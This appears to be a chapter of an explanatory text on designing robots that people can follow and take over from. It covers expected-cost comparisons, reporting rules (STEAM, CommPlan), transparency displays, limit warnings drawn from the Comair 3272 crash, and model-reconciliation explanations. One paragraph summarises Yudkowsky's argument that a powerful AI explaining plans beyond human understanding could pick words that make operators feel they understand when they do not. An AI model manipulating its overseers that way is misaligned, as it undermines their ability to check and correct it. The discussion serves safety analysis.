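A followable procedure may be slower or fail more often, so designers need a way to compare the costs. Let *T* be the time a procedure takes, *f* the chance that it fails, *r* the share of failures that people can repair, and *L* the time lost to an unrepaired failure. The expected cost is:

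*T* + *f*(1 − *r*)*L*

Suppose a hospital can choose between two procedures for its delivery robot. Under Procedure A, the robot recalculates the whole round after every stop. Under Procedure B, it visits the wards in a fixed order, so a porter can easily see what has gone wrong and carry on from there. An unrepaired failure wastes 100 minutes.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
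| Chance of failure | 5% | 8% |
| Share of failures people can repair | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of an unrepaired failure | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Expected cost | 13.5 minutes | 12.8 minutes |

B is better, although it is slower and fails more often. The margin is small and depends on the assumptions. If an unrepaired failure wasted less than about 74 minutes, A would be better. The formula also assumes that repairs take no time. People repair 7.2% of B's runs and 1.5% of A's, so A would be better if each repair took more than about 12 minutes.

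A would also be the better choice if it failed less than 4% of the time, the rate at which the two procedures break even with the other figures unchanged. If it failed 1% of the time, its expected loss would be 10.7 minutes. Only 0.7% of its runs would end in an unrepaired failure, fewer than with B, so A would be better however serious those failures were.

### The objection from better machines

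As machines improve, the rule could make them give up better methods to accommodate people who have less and less to contribute. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in 1998 in which players used engines. The engine was meant to calculate while the person supplied strategy. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that engines are now so strong that a person who changes an engine's move is much more likely to make it worse than better. People can still help by setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

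Bainbridge saw a similar problem in control rooms. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it makes little sense to ask a person to judge the computer's decisions.

The objection holds for some jobs, and the cost formula does favour A once its failures are rare enough. But people get less practice when failures are rare, so they can repair a smaller share of them. Designers should measure that share again as a machine improves. They can also keep a complex method and limit its disadvantages in three ways.

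**Training people.** If training raised the share of A's failures that people could repair from 30% to 60%, A's expected time would fall to 12 minutes, 0.8 less than B's. An eight-hour course for one porter would take 600 deliveries to save as much time as it used, so it makes sense only for staff who stay. People can sometimes learn even from superhuman machines. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a study in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying concepts that researchers had extracted from the chess engine AlphaZero. Training must continue, however, and Bainbridge noted that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training because they rarely have to step in.

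A robot can use complex methods for the parts of a task it does alone and connect them with simple steps. An arm might need elaborate software to grip a heavy housing, but the worker only has to follow four stages: lift, hold, wait for the bolts, let go. If the grip fails, the worker knows which stage the job has reached. The Seaquest policies with the shortest rules divide the work similarly.

**Checking the result independently.** A pharmacist can compare a delivered medicine with the prescription without knowing how the robot planned its route. If a half-minute check catches half of A's failures that would otherwise go unrepaired, before they do harm, A's expected time falls to 12.25 minutes, again less than B's. But a check covers only the errors its designers thought of, and finding an error does not show how to fix it. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a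 system performed worse with a computer's help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

Designers might also keep the complex method and have the machine explain it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued against relying on this in a powerful AI built for a limited task. He thinks such an AI's solutions, including its solutions to subproblems, should have reasonably short descriptions in its operators' concepts. People could then inspect the system directly to work out what it is doing. If the plan is beyond human understanding, the system has to choose words that will put its operators into a state that counts as "understanding". Yudkowsky considers this dangerous, partly because words can make people feel they understand a plan when they don't.

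He asks for reasonably short descriptions rather than the shortest possible ones, because a search that pushes one quality to its limit tends to push others to extremes too. A delivery robot poses much less danger than the systems he has in mind, but his argument still gives its designers a reason to simplify the procedure before working on the explanation. He adds that people should carry out crucial steps themselves unless this would make the system too slow to be useful. They can do so only if they understand those steps.

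## Reporting: what to tell a partner, and when

Even a porter who knows a delivery robot's round by heart can't take it over until she learns that the robot has stopped and which ward it served last. The rule on reporting requires the robot to tell her this without being asked. For example, it could say, "I've stopped at Ward 6 with the medicines for Wards 7 and 8 still on board."

An explanation gives the robot's reason for an action, such as taking a lift that broke down. A log is a record, such as motor readings for every second of a trip, that investigators may read after an accident. It can hold almost everything because it takes up only storage. Designers have to decide what is worth including in a report, because reading it takes up a busy person's attention.

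### Where the duty comes from

Around 1990, computer scientists developed joint intention theory, a formal account of what partners commit to when they decide to do something together. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) points out that drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate without being a team, while drivers in a convoy act more like a single agent. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) examines what keeps a convoy together.

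In their example, one driver leads another until the second recognises the way home. Suppose each intends only to do their part as long as the other does. If the leader realises she doesn't know where the follower lives, she has to give up the plan, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off. Even considerate drivers could run into trouble, because each knows the other might discover a reason to end the plan. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that he has recognised the road and drive on without him.

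It would not help to require both drivers to keep pursuing the goal until both know that it is achieved or impossible, because nobody can go on pursuing something they privately believe to be impossible. Levesque and colleagues therefore required only a "weak goal", which a partner has in any of these cases:

- They still want to achieve the goal.
- They believe the team has achieved it, and want this to be mutual knowledge.
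- They believe it is impossible, and want this to be mutual knowledge.

News that a goal has been achieved or is impossible is mutual knowledge when each partner believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. In a joint commitment, both partners start out wanting the goal, and each can count on the other to keep at least a weak goal until the news is mutual knowledge. Levesque and colleagues proved that a partner who privately discovers such news then has a new commitment to make it known.

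Their definition also lets partners drop a goal once both know the reason for it is gone, although the proofs about making news known don't cover this case. Later programs treat a pointless goal like an achieved or impossible one. If a doctor cancels a prescription, the robot could still deliver the medicine, but the trip would have no purpose. The duty to report applies to people too, so ward staff should tell the robot about the cancellation.

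This commitment lets partners work without constantly checking on each other, since no news means the goal still stands. It also creates a duty to report, which Asimov's First Law lacks. Under it, Speedy would have had to tell the engineers as soon as it found that it could not reach the selenium, even if nobody's life had depended on the trip.

The theory requires mutual knowledge, which doesn't always require communication. If a robot and a nurse are both looking at a locked door, neither has to mention it. But *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) notes that the theory leaves open when to communicate and what resources to spend on it. One early system had each agent announce success as soon as it believed the team had succeeded.

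### Weighing a message against silence

Milind Tambe's program STEAM added the cost of speaking. Tambe used it to coordinate teams of software agents, including simulated helicopter pilots in military exercises. In an earlier version, a commander had flown back to base alone without telling the rest of the company. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes how STEAM prevents this. When an agent learns that a team goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, it sends a message if:

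τ × *C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub>

Here τ is the probability that the others don't already know, *C*<sub>mt</sub> is the cost to the team if they act without knowing, and *C*<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message.

Suppose a delivery robot finds a door locked and estimates a 30% chance that its partner, a porter heading that way, doesn't know. A wasted trip would take the porter 60 seconds, and a message takes 5. Speaking saves an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 seconds, which is more than the message takes, so the robot should speak. If the porter has just come from that door and the chance is only 5%, speaking saves an average of 3 seconds, so the robot should stay silent. The break-even chance is about 8%. If the porter were carrying urgent medicine and a wasted trip did as much harm as 600 seconds of delay, the robot should speak even at 5%. Tambe's pilots followed the same logic in clear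 weather. They didn't announce each waypoint they passed, but they did announce enemy tanks, because the rare pilot who had missed one would be in serious trouble.

Often a robot isn't sure that there is a problem. Let δ be the probability that the problem is real and *C*<sub>n</sub> the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The condition becomes:

δ × τ × *C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ) × *C*<sub>n</sub>

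Suppose that when the card reader shows a red light, the door is locked only half the time, and that a false alarm sends the porter on a 20-second detour. With the other figures from the first case, saying "the door is locked" saves 9 seconds on average but loses 15. For such cases, STEAM has a second type of message, which warns of a threat without calling off the plan. Saying "the door may be locked" causes no detour. If its vagueness loses 2 seconds, the total loss is 7 seconds, which is less than the 9 saved, so the warning is worth giving.

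In STEAM, a report also includes any information the next step depends on. A pilot who spots a tank reports its position and direction as well as the need to change course, so the others know which way to turn. By the same reasoning, a robot that cannot finish its round should also tell ward staff where the medicines are.

Tambe compared three teams of four simulated pilots under six sets of conditions. The balanced team used the formula, the cautious team always sent messages, and the reckless team sent them only when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious one sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed even in normal conditions, because nobody sent a necessary message and the company got stuck on the way. The balanced team also began announcing waypoints when visibility was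 poor.

These were software agents with identical sensors, and STEAM estimated τ by assuming that agents in the same place see the same things. That assumption is unreliable for people and robots. A nurse standing beside the robot may be looking at a patient, and the robot's sensors may detect things she cannot. Designers should therefore assume a higher τ than STEAM would when the partner is a person.

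### CommPlan

People also have less attention to spare than software does, and two messages in quick succession can disrupt their work more than two spread over a minute. In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) account for this in CommPlan, a program that decides if, when and what a robot should communicate. They tested it in a mock kitchen where a person and a robot arm prepared four meals. The person made and wrapped sandwiches while the arm poured juice into cups. The two could not work at the same spot at once, so each could use information about where the other was going.

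The robot could state what it was about to do and where, ask where the person was going, or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular spot. Only the first of these is a report, but all three interrupt. In the kitchen task, the cost of a message sent *t* seconds after the previous one was:

15<sup>1 − *t*/3</sup> for the first 3 seconds, and 1 after that

The robot therefore lost 15 points if it sent a second message immediately after the first, about 4 points if it waited 1.5 seconds, and 1 point if it waited 3 seconds. It also lost points if it announced an action and then did something else.

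CommPlan estimates what it can't observe, which in this task is the person's next destination. The researchers first recorded three people doing the task without any messages, and the program learned from these recordings how people usually move from one step to the next. They then specified by hand how messages would change people's behaviour, for example by assuming that a person answers a question 90% of the time. During the task, the program updated its probabilities for where the person was heading. Every 0.3 seconds it compared the likely results of moving, waiting and sending each possible message, and chose the best option.

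Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. One was silent. Another followed hand-written rules, such as announcing each new activity and asking a question when the person's destination was unclear. The third used CommPlan. The score subtracted points for time and for collisions, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Robot | Average score | Average time | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
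| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than the silent robot (*p* < 0.05) and the robot with hand-written rules (*p* < 0.01). The differences in time (*p* = 0.11) and in participants' ratings of the robots were not significant. On average, the hand-written rules did slightly worse than silence, and they produced one message fewer than CommPlan. The timing and content of messages therefore seem to matter more than their number.

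Part of CommPlan's advantage may come from planning movements and messages together. The other two robots chose their movements as if they could not communicate, so the one with hand-written rules could not plan to ask for a spot and then use it. CommPlan sometimes repeated itself, telling one person twice about the same cup. Designers can discourage this by raising the penalty for sending messages, but Unhelkar and colleagues found that the penalties became harder to set as the number of possible messages grew.

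### Three levels of information

A robot can also keep information on a display, where people look at it when they have time. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, divide what such a display should show into three levels. They adapted the levels from a well-known account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. For a search robot, the levels might look like this:

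| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's state, goals and proposed actions | Going down the east stairs, battery at 60% |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The west stairs are blocked |
| 3 | Predicted results, chances of success and uncertainty | Arrival in six minutes, with a one in five chance of getting stuck |

Level 2 includes reasons, so it overlaps with explanation. The levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They expected more information to increase people's workload, though less so if the machine worked out the projections. They did not expect more information always to raise trust, because a display that shows a machine is unreliable should make people trust it less.

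The evidence mostly suggests that transparency improves performance. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen's own research group reported that operators consistently did better as the agents became more transparent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of them based on Chen's levels. It found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised a machine or responded to its proposals. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also found that people depended more on the machine, which helps only when the machine is right.

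However, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of a series of missions, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. A fuller display, which showed how the program had reached its advice, made people faster but no more accurate. But when the researchers pooled all their studies of this task, the fuller display improved both speed and accuracy and reduced perceived workload.

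Tatasciore and colleagues also let people decide when to see the fuller display. People chose it for 41% of missions, more often when the mission seemed difficult, but their accuracy did not improve. Some kinds of information may not help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a fuller display helped people judge a program's advice more accurately, but a label giving the program's confidence did not.

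In most of this research, people at a screen judge a machine's plan. Only one of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review was about robotics, and more than half were military. The results therefore apply better to the operator of a search robot than to a worker at a bench, who can't read three levels of text while holding a heavy housing with both hands.

### Warning that a limit is near

The hardest thing to report is that the robot is still coping but may soon fail. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes this problem in aircraft. As ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the plane tends to roll, and the autopilot corrects for it. The plane keeps flying as it should, so the crew may notice nothing. When the autopilot can't correct any further, the crew suddenly has to take over a plane that is already hard to control.

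Comair flight 3272 crashed in this way near Monroe, Michigan, in January 1997. The plane had collected a thin layer of rough ice while descending on autopilot. The autopilot then disconnected automatically, the pilots lost control, and all 29 people on board died (US Federal Aviation Administration, *Embraer EMB-120RT*). The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilots might not have noticed the plane's gradually worsening performance because the autopilot was on (*Comair Findings*, reproduced by the same agency).

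The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when the machine's effort passes a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues argue that designers inevitably set such thresholds too early or too late. Suppose a robot arm can grip a housing with a force of up to 100 newtons. Oil is seeping onto the surface, so the force it needs rises from 60 newtons by 2 every second. The housing stays perfectly still for 20 seconds and then slips. The warning time is:

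(limit − threshold) / rate of increase

An alarm at 90 newtons gives the worker 5 seconds to react. If the force rose by 10 newtons a second, the same alarm would give only 1 second, less than the average driver needs to start taking over a car. Lowering the threshold to 70 newtons would give 15 seconds in the slow case and 3 in the fast one, but the alarm would also go off for every heavier housing that needs a steady, safe 75 newtons.

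The arm could instead divide its remaining force by the rate of increase to estimate how long it has before reaching its limit, and warn the worker when this falls below 10 seconds. It would then warn at 80 newtons in the slow case, almost immediately in the fast case, and not at all if the force held steady at 75. But noisy readings make the rate hard to estimate, and the calculation cannot predict a sudden failure.

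A person working beside a straining colleague can see the effort and ask about it. Klein and colleagues want machines to make their effort visible too, and to signal when they are having trouble or taking extreme action. A sound that plays whenever the automation is active doesn't work, because people find it a nuisance and usually remove it. Researchers have had more success with vibrations on the skin, which let pilots stay aware of what the automation is doing without interrupting other tasks. A robot arm might show its grip as a bar of light that lengthens as it squeezes harder, so the worker could notice an unusual reading before any alarm.

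Aviation authorities have also dealt with the problem by disconnecting the automation. AINonline's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that the FAA required one type of aircraft to have a system that disconnects the autopilot before a stall, so that the pilot takes control in time to prevent it. An FAA circular, since cancelled, advised care in using the autopilot in icing conditions because it can mask changes in how the plane handles. Disconnecting the automation is suitable only when the person can take over, as a pilot who can fly by hand does. The worker can't hold up the housing, so the arm has to give its warning while it still has a firm grip.

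### Recorders

Flight recorders showed investigators what the Comair autopilot had been doing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*, it had banked the plane left for a turn and then moved the control wheel to the right to limit the roll. The pilots may not have noticed this at the time. The recorders that Murphy and Woods wanted for robots could likewise show investigators what a robot did that its human partners may have missed.

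A recorder helps only after an accident, so it can't replace a report. But it should store the robot's reports along with its sensor readings, including when the robot sent each report and whether anyone acknowledged it. Otherwise investigators may be unable to tell whether a worker ignored a warning or never received it.

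## Explaining decisions in terms people can follow

An explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", so the robot has to know or guess what the person is comparing its choice with. For example, a delivery robot might tell a nurse that it is coming through the basement and will be ten minutes late. She can plan around the delay, but she may also want to know why the robot chose the basement. The answer might be that cleaners were washing the floor, if she means "rather than the main corridor", or that the lift was out of order, if she means "rather than the lift".

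### Choosing what to include

The comparison also shows what the robot can leave out of its explanation. It went through the basement partly because its battery was charged and someone had ordered medicine. But both would also have been true if it had taken the corridor, so neither explains why it chose the basement. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, take this idea from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who describes explanations as typically contrastive.

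What the robot should include also depends on the listener. A nurse who has just walked past the cleaners doesn't need to hear about them. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a doctor explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to the patient. The robot and the listener also need a shared vocabulary, as they do for procedures.

### What people ask robots

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores such as folding clothes or cooking. They also read two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each one, they wrote down what they would want to ask the robot, and rated how important it was that a robot could answer. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories,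 including these:

| Category | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | What did you put in the salad? | 21.4% |
| Abilities | Can you do it faster? | 12.6% |
| Assessment of the work | Is the food safe to eat? | 10.7% |
| Why | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | 9.8% |
| Possible problems | What happens if you drop something? | 6.1% |

Questions about possible problems were fairly rare but had the highest average importance, 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second lowest of the 12 categories. This seems to be only weak evidence against the rule on giving reasons, because the videos mostly showed robots succeeding, and people have less cause to ask why when nothing has gone wrong. The range was also narrow, since no category averaged below 3.5.

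Many of the most common questions are about facts rather than reasons, so a robot that reports well would answer them in advance. Questions about task details made up 36% of those prompted by the written reports but only 16% of those prompted by videos, where people could see the details for themselves. People with little experience of robots also asked about task details more often (23.3%) than more experienced people did (15.7%), while the more experienced people asked more about possible problems.

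Only 28% of the why-questions named an alternative, as in asking why the robot chose an orange and not some other fruit. For the rest, a robot would have to infer the alternative. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest it could look at which other fruit was on the table.

### When people want an explanation

People want reasons much more when a robot fails or does something odd. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation and rated ways the robot could respond. An explanation of the robot's actions was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot did its job normally. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited fewer situations.

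People seem to want robots to explain failures in words even when the robots also gesture. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. They thought it should explain, whether or not it shook its head or kept moving its arm. Their questions depended on what it did. For example, if it shook its head without moving its arm, they asked why it had disobeyed. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of robots that fetch medical items, found that 63.9% of people preferred a robot to be open about its failure in words. Preferences did not vary significantly with the type of failure.

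Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, measured how surprise affects people's desire for an explanation. Their 33 participants read about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. For example, when asked to load used cups into the dishwasher, it went to the dishwasher first and left the cups on the table. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half of people wanted one at some level of surprise, about 77% would want one at the next level.

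Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 1.53 |
| The overall goal alone | 1.59 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The key circumstances, plus an unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| The key circumstances | 4.38 |

In the dishwasher case, the key circumstance is that the robot cannot open the door with its hands full. "I am loading the dishwasher" is true and short, but it doesn't explain the surprising behavior. People judged longer explanations to be better than that but worse than the key circumstances alone, which supports being selective. These opinions come from people at academic institutions who read about a robot, so they show only what people think would help.

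Wang and colleagues turned the finding about surprise into a simple program. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it, so the same sequence needs no explanation next time. Designers can start with empty lists, so that the robot explains everything once, or fill in common pairs such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate lists for different people. The method assumes that one explanation is enough. Because each list depends only on the previous action, the robot will also fail to explain a familiar sequence that is odd for some other reason.

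### Model reconciliation

A list of expected actions helps a robot decide when to explain, but not what to say. Chakraborti and colleagues treat choosing what to say as model reconciliation, which means correcting the person's beliefs until the robot's plan makes sense to them. The robot compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the person's model. It needs to explain when its plan is the best one in its own model but not in the person's.

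Suppose a delivery robot can reach a ward by three routes, which take 5, 7 and 9 minutes. It takes the longest, because a door on the first is locked and a lift on the second is broken. The nurse knows neither fact. She also doesn't know that the robot's battery is at 60%, which is enough for any of the routes. The robot could work out an explanation in four steps:

1. It finds the best plan in its own model, which is the 9-minute route.
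2. It finds the best plan in the nurse's model, which is the 5-minute route. If the two plans matched, it could stop here.
3. It lists the differences between the models: the door, the lift and the battery.
4. It tries correcting one difference at a time, then two, and so on, and works out the nurse's best plan again after each attempt. It stops when that plan is its own.

| What the robot tells the nurse | Route she then thinks is best |
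|---|---|
| Nothing | First (5 minutes) |
| The battery is at 60% | First (5 minutes) |
| The lift is broken | First (5 minutes) |
| The door is locked | Second (7 minutes) |
| The door is locked and the lift is broken | Third (9 minutes) |
| All three facts | Third (9 minutes) |

Telling the nurse about the door alone is not enough, because the nurse would then expect the second route. Telling the nurse about both the door and the lift is enough, and mentioning the battery as well changes nothing. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest sufficient set of corrections a minimally complete explanation.

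In symbols, let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and infinite if the plan cannot work. Let *M*<sub>H</sub> be the person's model and *E* a set of corrections taken from the robot's model. *E* completely explains π if no other plan π′ is cheaper once the person accepts the corrections:

*C*(π, *M*<sub>H</sub> + *E*) ≤ *C*(π′, *M*<sub>H</sub> + *E*), for every π′

A narrower question needs a shorter explanation. If the nurse asks only why the robot didn't take the first route, it has to explain only why it rejected that route, and the locked door is a complete answer. The broken lift matters only if she goes on to ask about the second route, or if she asked from the start why the robot chose the third.

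A complete explanation can still fail later, when the person learns something new. Suppose there is also a tunnel that takes 8 minutes. The nurse thinks it is closed, but it is open and the robot is too wide for it. For now, the facts about the door and the lift are enough to explain the robot's choice. If she later hears that the tunnel is open, she will think the robot should have used it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can invalidate it. Here, a monotonic explanation would also mention the robot's width.

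Finding the shortest explanation can take a lot of computing. The number of possible sets of corrections grows from eight for three differences to more than a million for twenty, and the robot may have to plan again for each set it tries. Long explanations also burden people. *EAGER* (Zhang, 2021) describes methods for breaking an explanation into pieces that the robot gives during the task, in an order it has learned. The delivery robot might mention the door as it passes the first turning and the lift as it passes the second.

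Chakraborti and colleagues tested the approach with people who played the commander of a search robot. When participants had to explain the robot's plan, they tended to list every difference between the two maps. They gave minimally complete explanations only when the researchers restricted communication. People who received either kind of explanation could tell whether a plan was the best available.

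The method assumes that once people have the right facts, they can work out the best plan. That is reasonable for a choice among three routes but not for a round of thirty deliveries, where a nurse could know every relevant fact and still not see why the robot put them in the order it did. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled the limits of people's reasoning.

### Explaining a plan or choosing another

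A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by adopting an explicable plan, one close to what the person expects. Chakraborti and colleagues combine the two options by having the robot minimise:

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan to the robot

In one example, a search robot has to take a picture inside a collapsed building, and the commander expects it to use a passage that is now blocked. The robot's most efficient route runs through gaps opened by the collapse, but explaining it means correcting three of the commander's beliefs about the building. The robot could instead clear some rubble and follow a route that requires only one correction, about the blocked passage. This is a compromise, since the robot does extra work and still has something to explain.

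The designer's choice of α determines which plan the robot picks. Suppose clearing the rubble takes ten extra minutes. The total is then 1 + 10α for that plan and 3 for the quickest route, so the robot clears rubble if α is below 0.2. At that value, the designer is counting each correction as equal to five minutes of work. This would be far too high for a sentence spoken to someone nearby, but it might be reasonable over a failing radio link. Corrections also last, whereas a detour takes extra time on every trip.

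### When the robot does not know what the person believes

So far the robot has known exactly what the person believes, which is rare. In another example from Chakraborti and colleagues, the robot is unsure about four points, including whether the commander thinks a certain path is open, so there are 16 possible versions of the commander's model. The robot can look for one explanation that works for all of them, but that explanation may include things the commander already knows, which is annoying and may reduce trust.

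The robot can avoid this by asking first. If the commander says they already know that a path has collapsed, the robot may have nothing left to explain. The same method works for several listeners, because explaining a decision to two people with different beliefs is much like explaining it to one person whose beliefs the robot is unsure of.

A robot can also start from the person's question, which reveals part of what they believe. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, did this with a robot arm on a wheelchair, built for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the arm can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object and compares them with the robot's data:

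1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact available, so that the user is mistaken?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is some condition for the action unmet, or has the robot never learned it?

The robot bases its explanation on the first check that accounts for the problem. For example, if a user asks why the arm won't grasp the greenish cup, the robot may answer that it can't see a greenish cup.

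In these cases the robot may be the one with the false belief, so Besch and colleagues let the user dispute its explanation. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot corrects its model. If the robot has missed an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each. The system was right every time about objects the robot had not located, 78.8% of the time about unmet conditions, and 78.1% of the time in its suggestions for recovery. The same language model did considerably worse when it had only the camera picture and no data from the robot. Some errors occurred because the model misunderstood terms in the robot's database, such as a kitchen cabinet's Ikea product name, which it sometimes took to mean a bag. A short dictionary of such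 terms raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4%. The researchers have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

### Explanations from logs and plans

For explanations after the event, the usual starting point is the robot's log. Wachowiak and colleagues describe one system of this kind, which works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's software records what it does while it works.
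2. A program stores the entries in a database that it can search by meaning.
3. When someone asks a question, the program retrieves the most relevant entries.
4. A language model turns these entries into an answer.

A full log can be very long, so retrieval keeps the material short enough for the model to handle. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) lists systems that extend this approach by interpreting camera pictures, drawing on memories of past tasks, or combining the log with the robot's models of its task and surroundings.

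Robots need this extra material to answer contrastive questions. A log entry showing that the robot entered the basement at 14:02 isn't enough to explain why it didn't take the lift. The robot must also have stored the lift's status, or the plans it rejected and how it scored them. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend their list of questions to designers deciding what to record, because a language model without the relevant data may generate a plausible but unfounded answer.

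Some methods can explain a robot's decisions without access to its program. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a simple, readable model to imitate a machine's observed behaviour, then had a language model use it to explain the behaviour. People who read these explanations predicted the machine's next actions more accurately. But an explanation can fit a machine's behaviour without being faithful, that is, without stating what produced the decision.

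### Whether explaining a failure helps people fix it

A robot's explanation of a failure is useful if it helps the listener fix the problem. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that fails to pick up a screw. If the screw is out of reach, a worker should move the container closer, but that may not help if something is blocking the robot's view. "I could not pick up the screw" is true in both cases, so the worker can't work out from it what to do.

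Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, compared explanations of this kind. People with no training in robotics watched a simulated robot fail to move an object in a kitchen, and had to identify the cause and choose a remedy. Some received no explanation, and some learned only that the robot could not find the object. Others also learned what it had just finished doing, the circumstances of the failure, or both. Those who learned both did best. Their explanation said that the robot had finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something was hiding it.

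Timing may matter as well. LeMasurier and colleagues showed 186 people videos of a robot assembling kits of gearbox parts while someone interfered, for example by moving the screws. One version of the robot explained a failure afterwards. Another continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan and explained as soon as one failed. People found the early explanations more understandable and better timed, and rated that robot as more intelligent and trustworthy. But the early explanations also gave an underlying cause, while the later ones named only the step that had failed, so the advantage may come from the content. It also seems to help if a robot recognises its mistakes. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people generally considered the same failures less severe when the robot noticed at once and began to correct them.

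A robot that can identify a fix but cannot carry it out can ask a person for what it needs. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can act on such requests. In an online game, 62 people played a robot in trouble and wrote requests for help, and 178 others tried to carry them out. The helpers had to drive the robot to a goal, connect two of its parts, fetch an object, or find the robot and then repair it. Some helpers had reference information, such as labels on the parts, but none could ask questions about the requests.

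Informed helpers succeeded in 76.2% of attempts and uninformed ones in 47.9%, partly because the two groups received some different requests. On the 321 requests that both groups tried, the rates were about 77% and 60%. This gap remained even though the writers knew what information their helpers might lack, which shows how hard it is to write for someone who knows less. Uninformed helpers also reported a heavier workload.

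The repair task had the widest gap. Its parts had invented names such as "Vornak", which meant nothing to a helper without the labels:

| How the request identified the parts | Informed helpers succeeded | Uninformed helpers succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| By name only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| By name and appearance | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| By appearance only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers chose their own wording, so other differences between the requests may have contributed. Still, adding a part's colour and shape did not seem to hinder people who knew its name. When helpers had to fetch an object, the groups differed only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant, probably because helpers could learn the names of rooms by entering them. A robot with time for only one sentence should therefore tell the helper what they cannot find out alone.

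Requests written by language models were also harder for uninformed people to follow. Ekpo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write 24 requests, which 70 people then tried to follow. Informed helpers succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 57.5%, a gap of about 16 points, similar to the gap for human writers. Both groups received the same requests, so the experiment did not test whether the models could have written better ones if they had known who would be reading.

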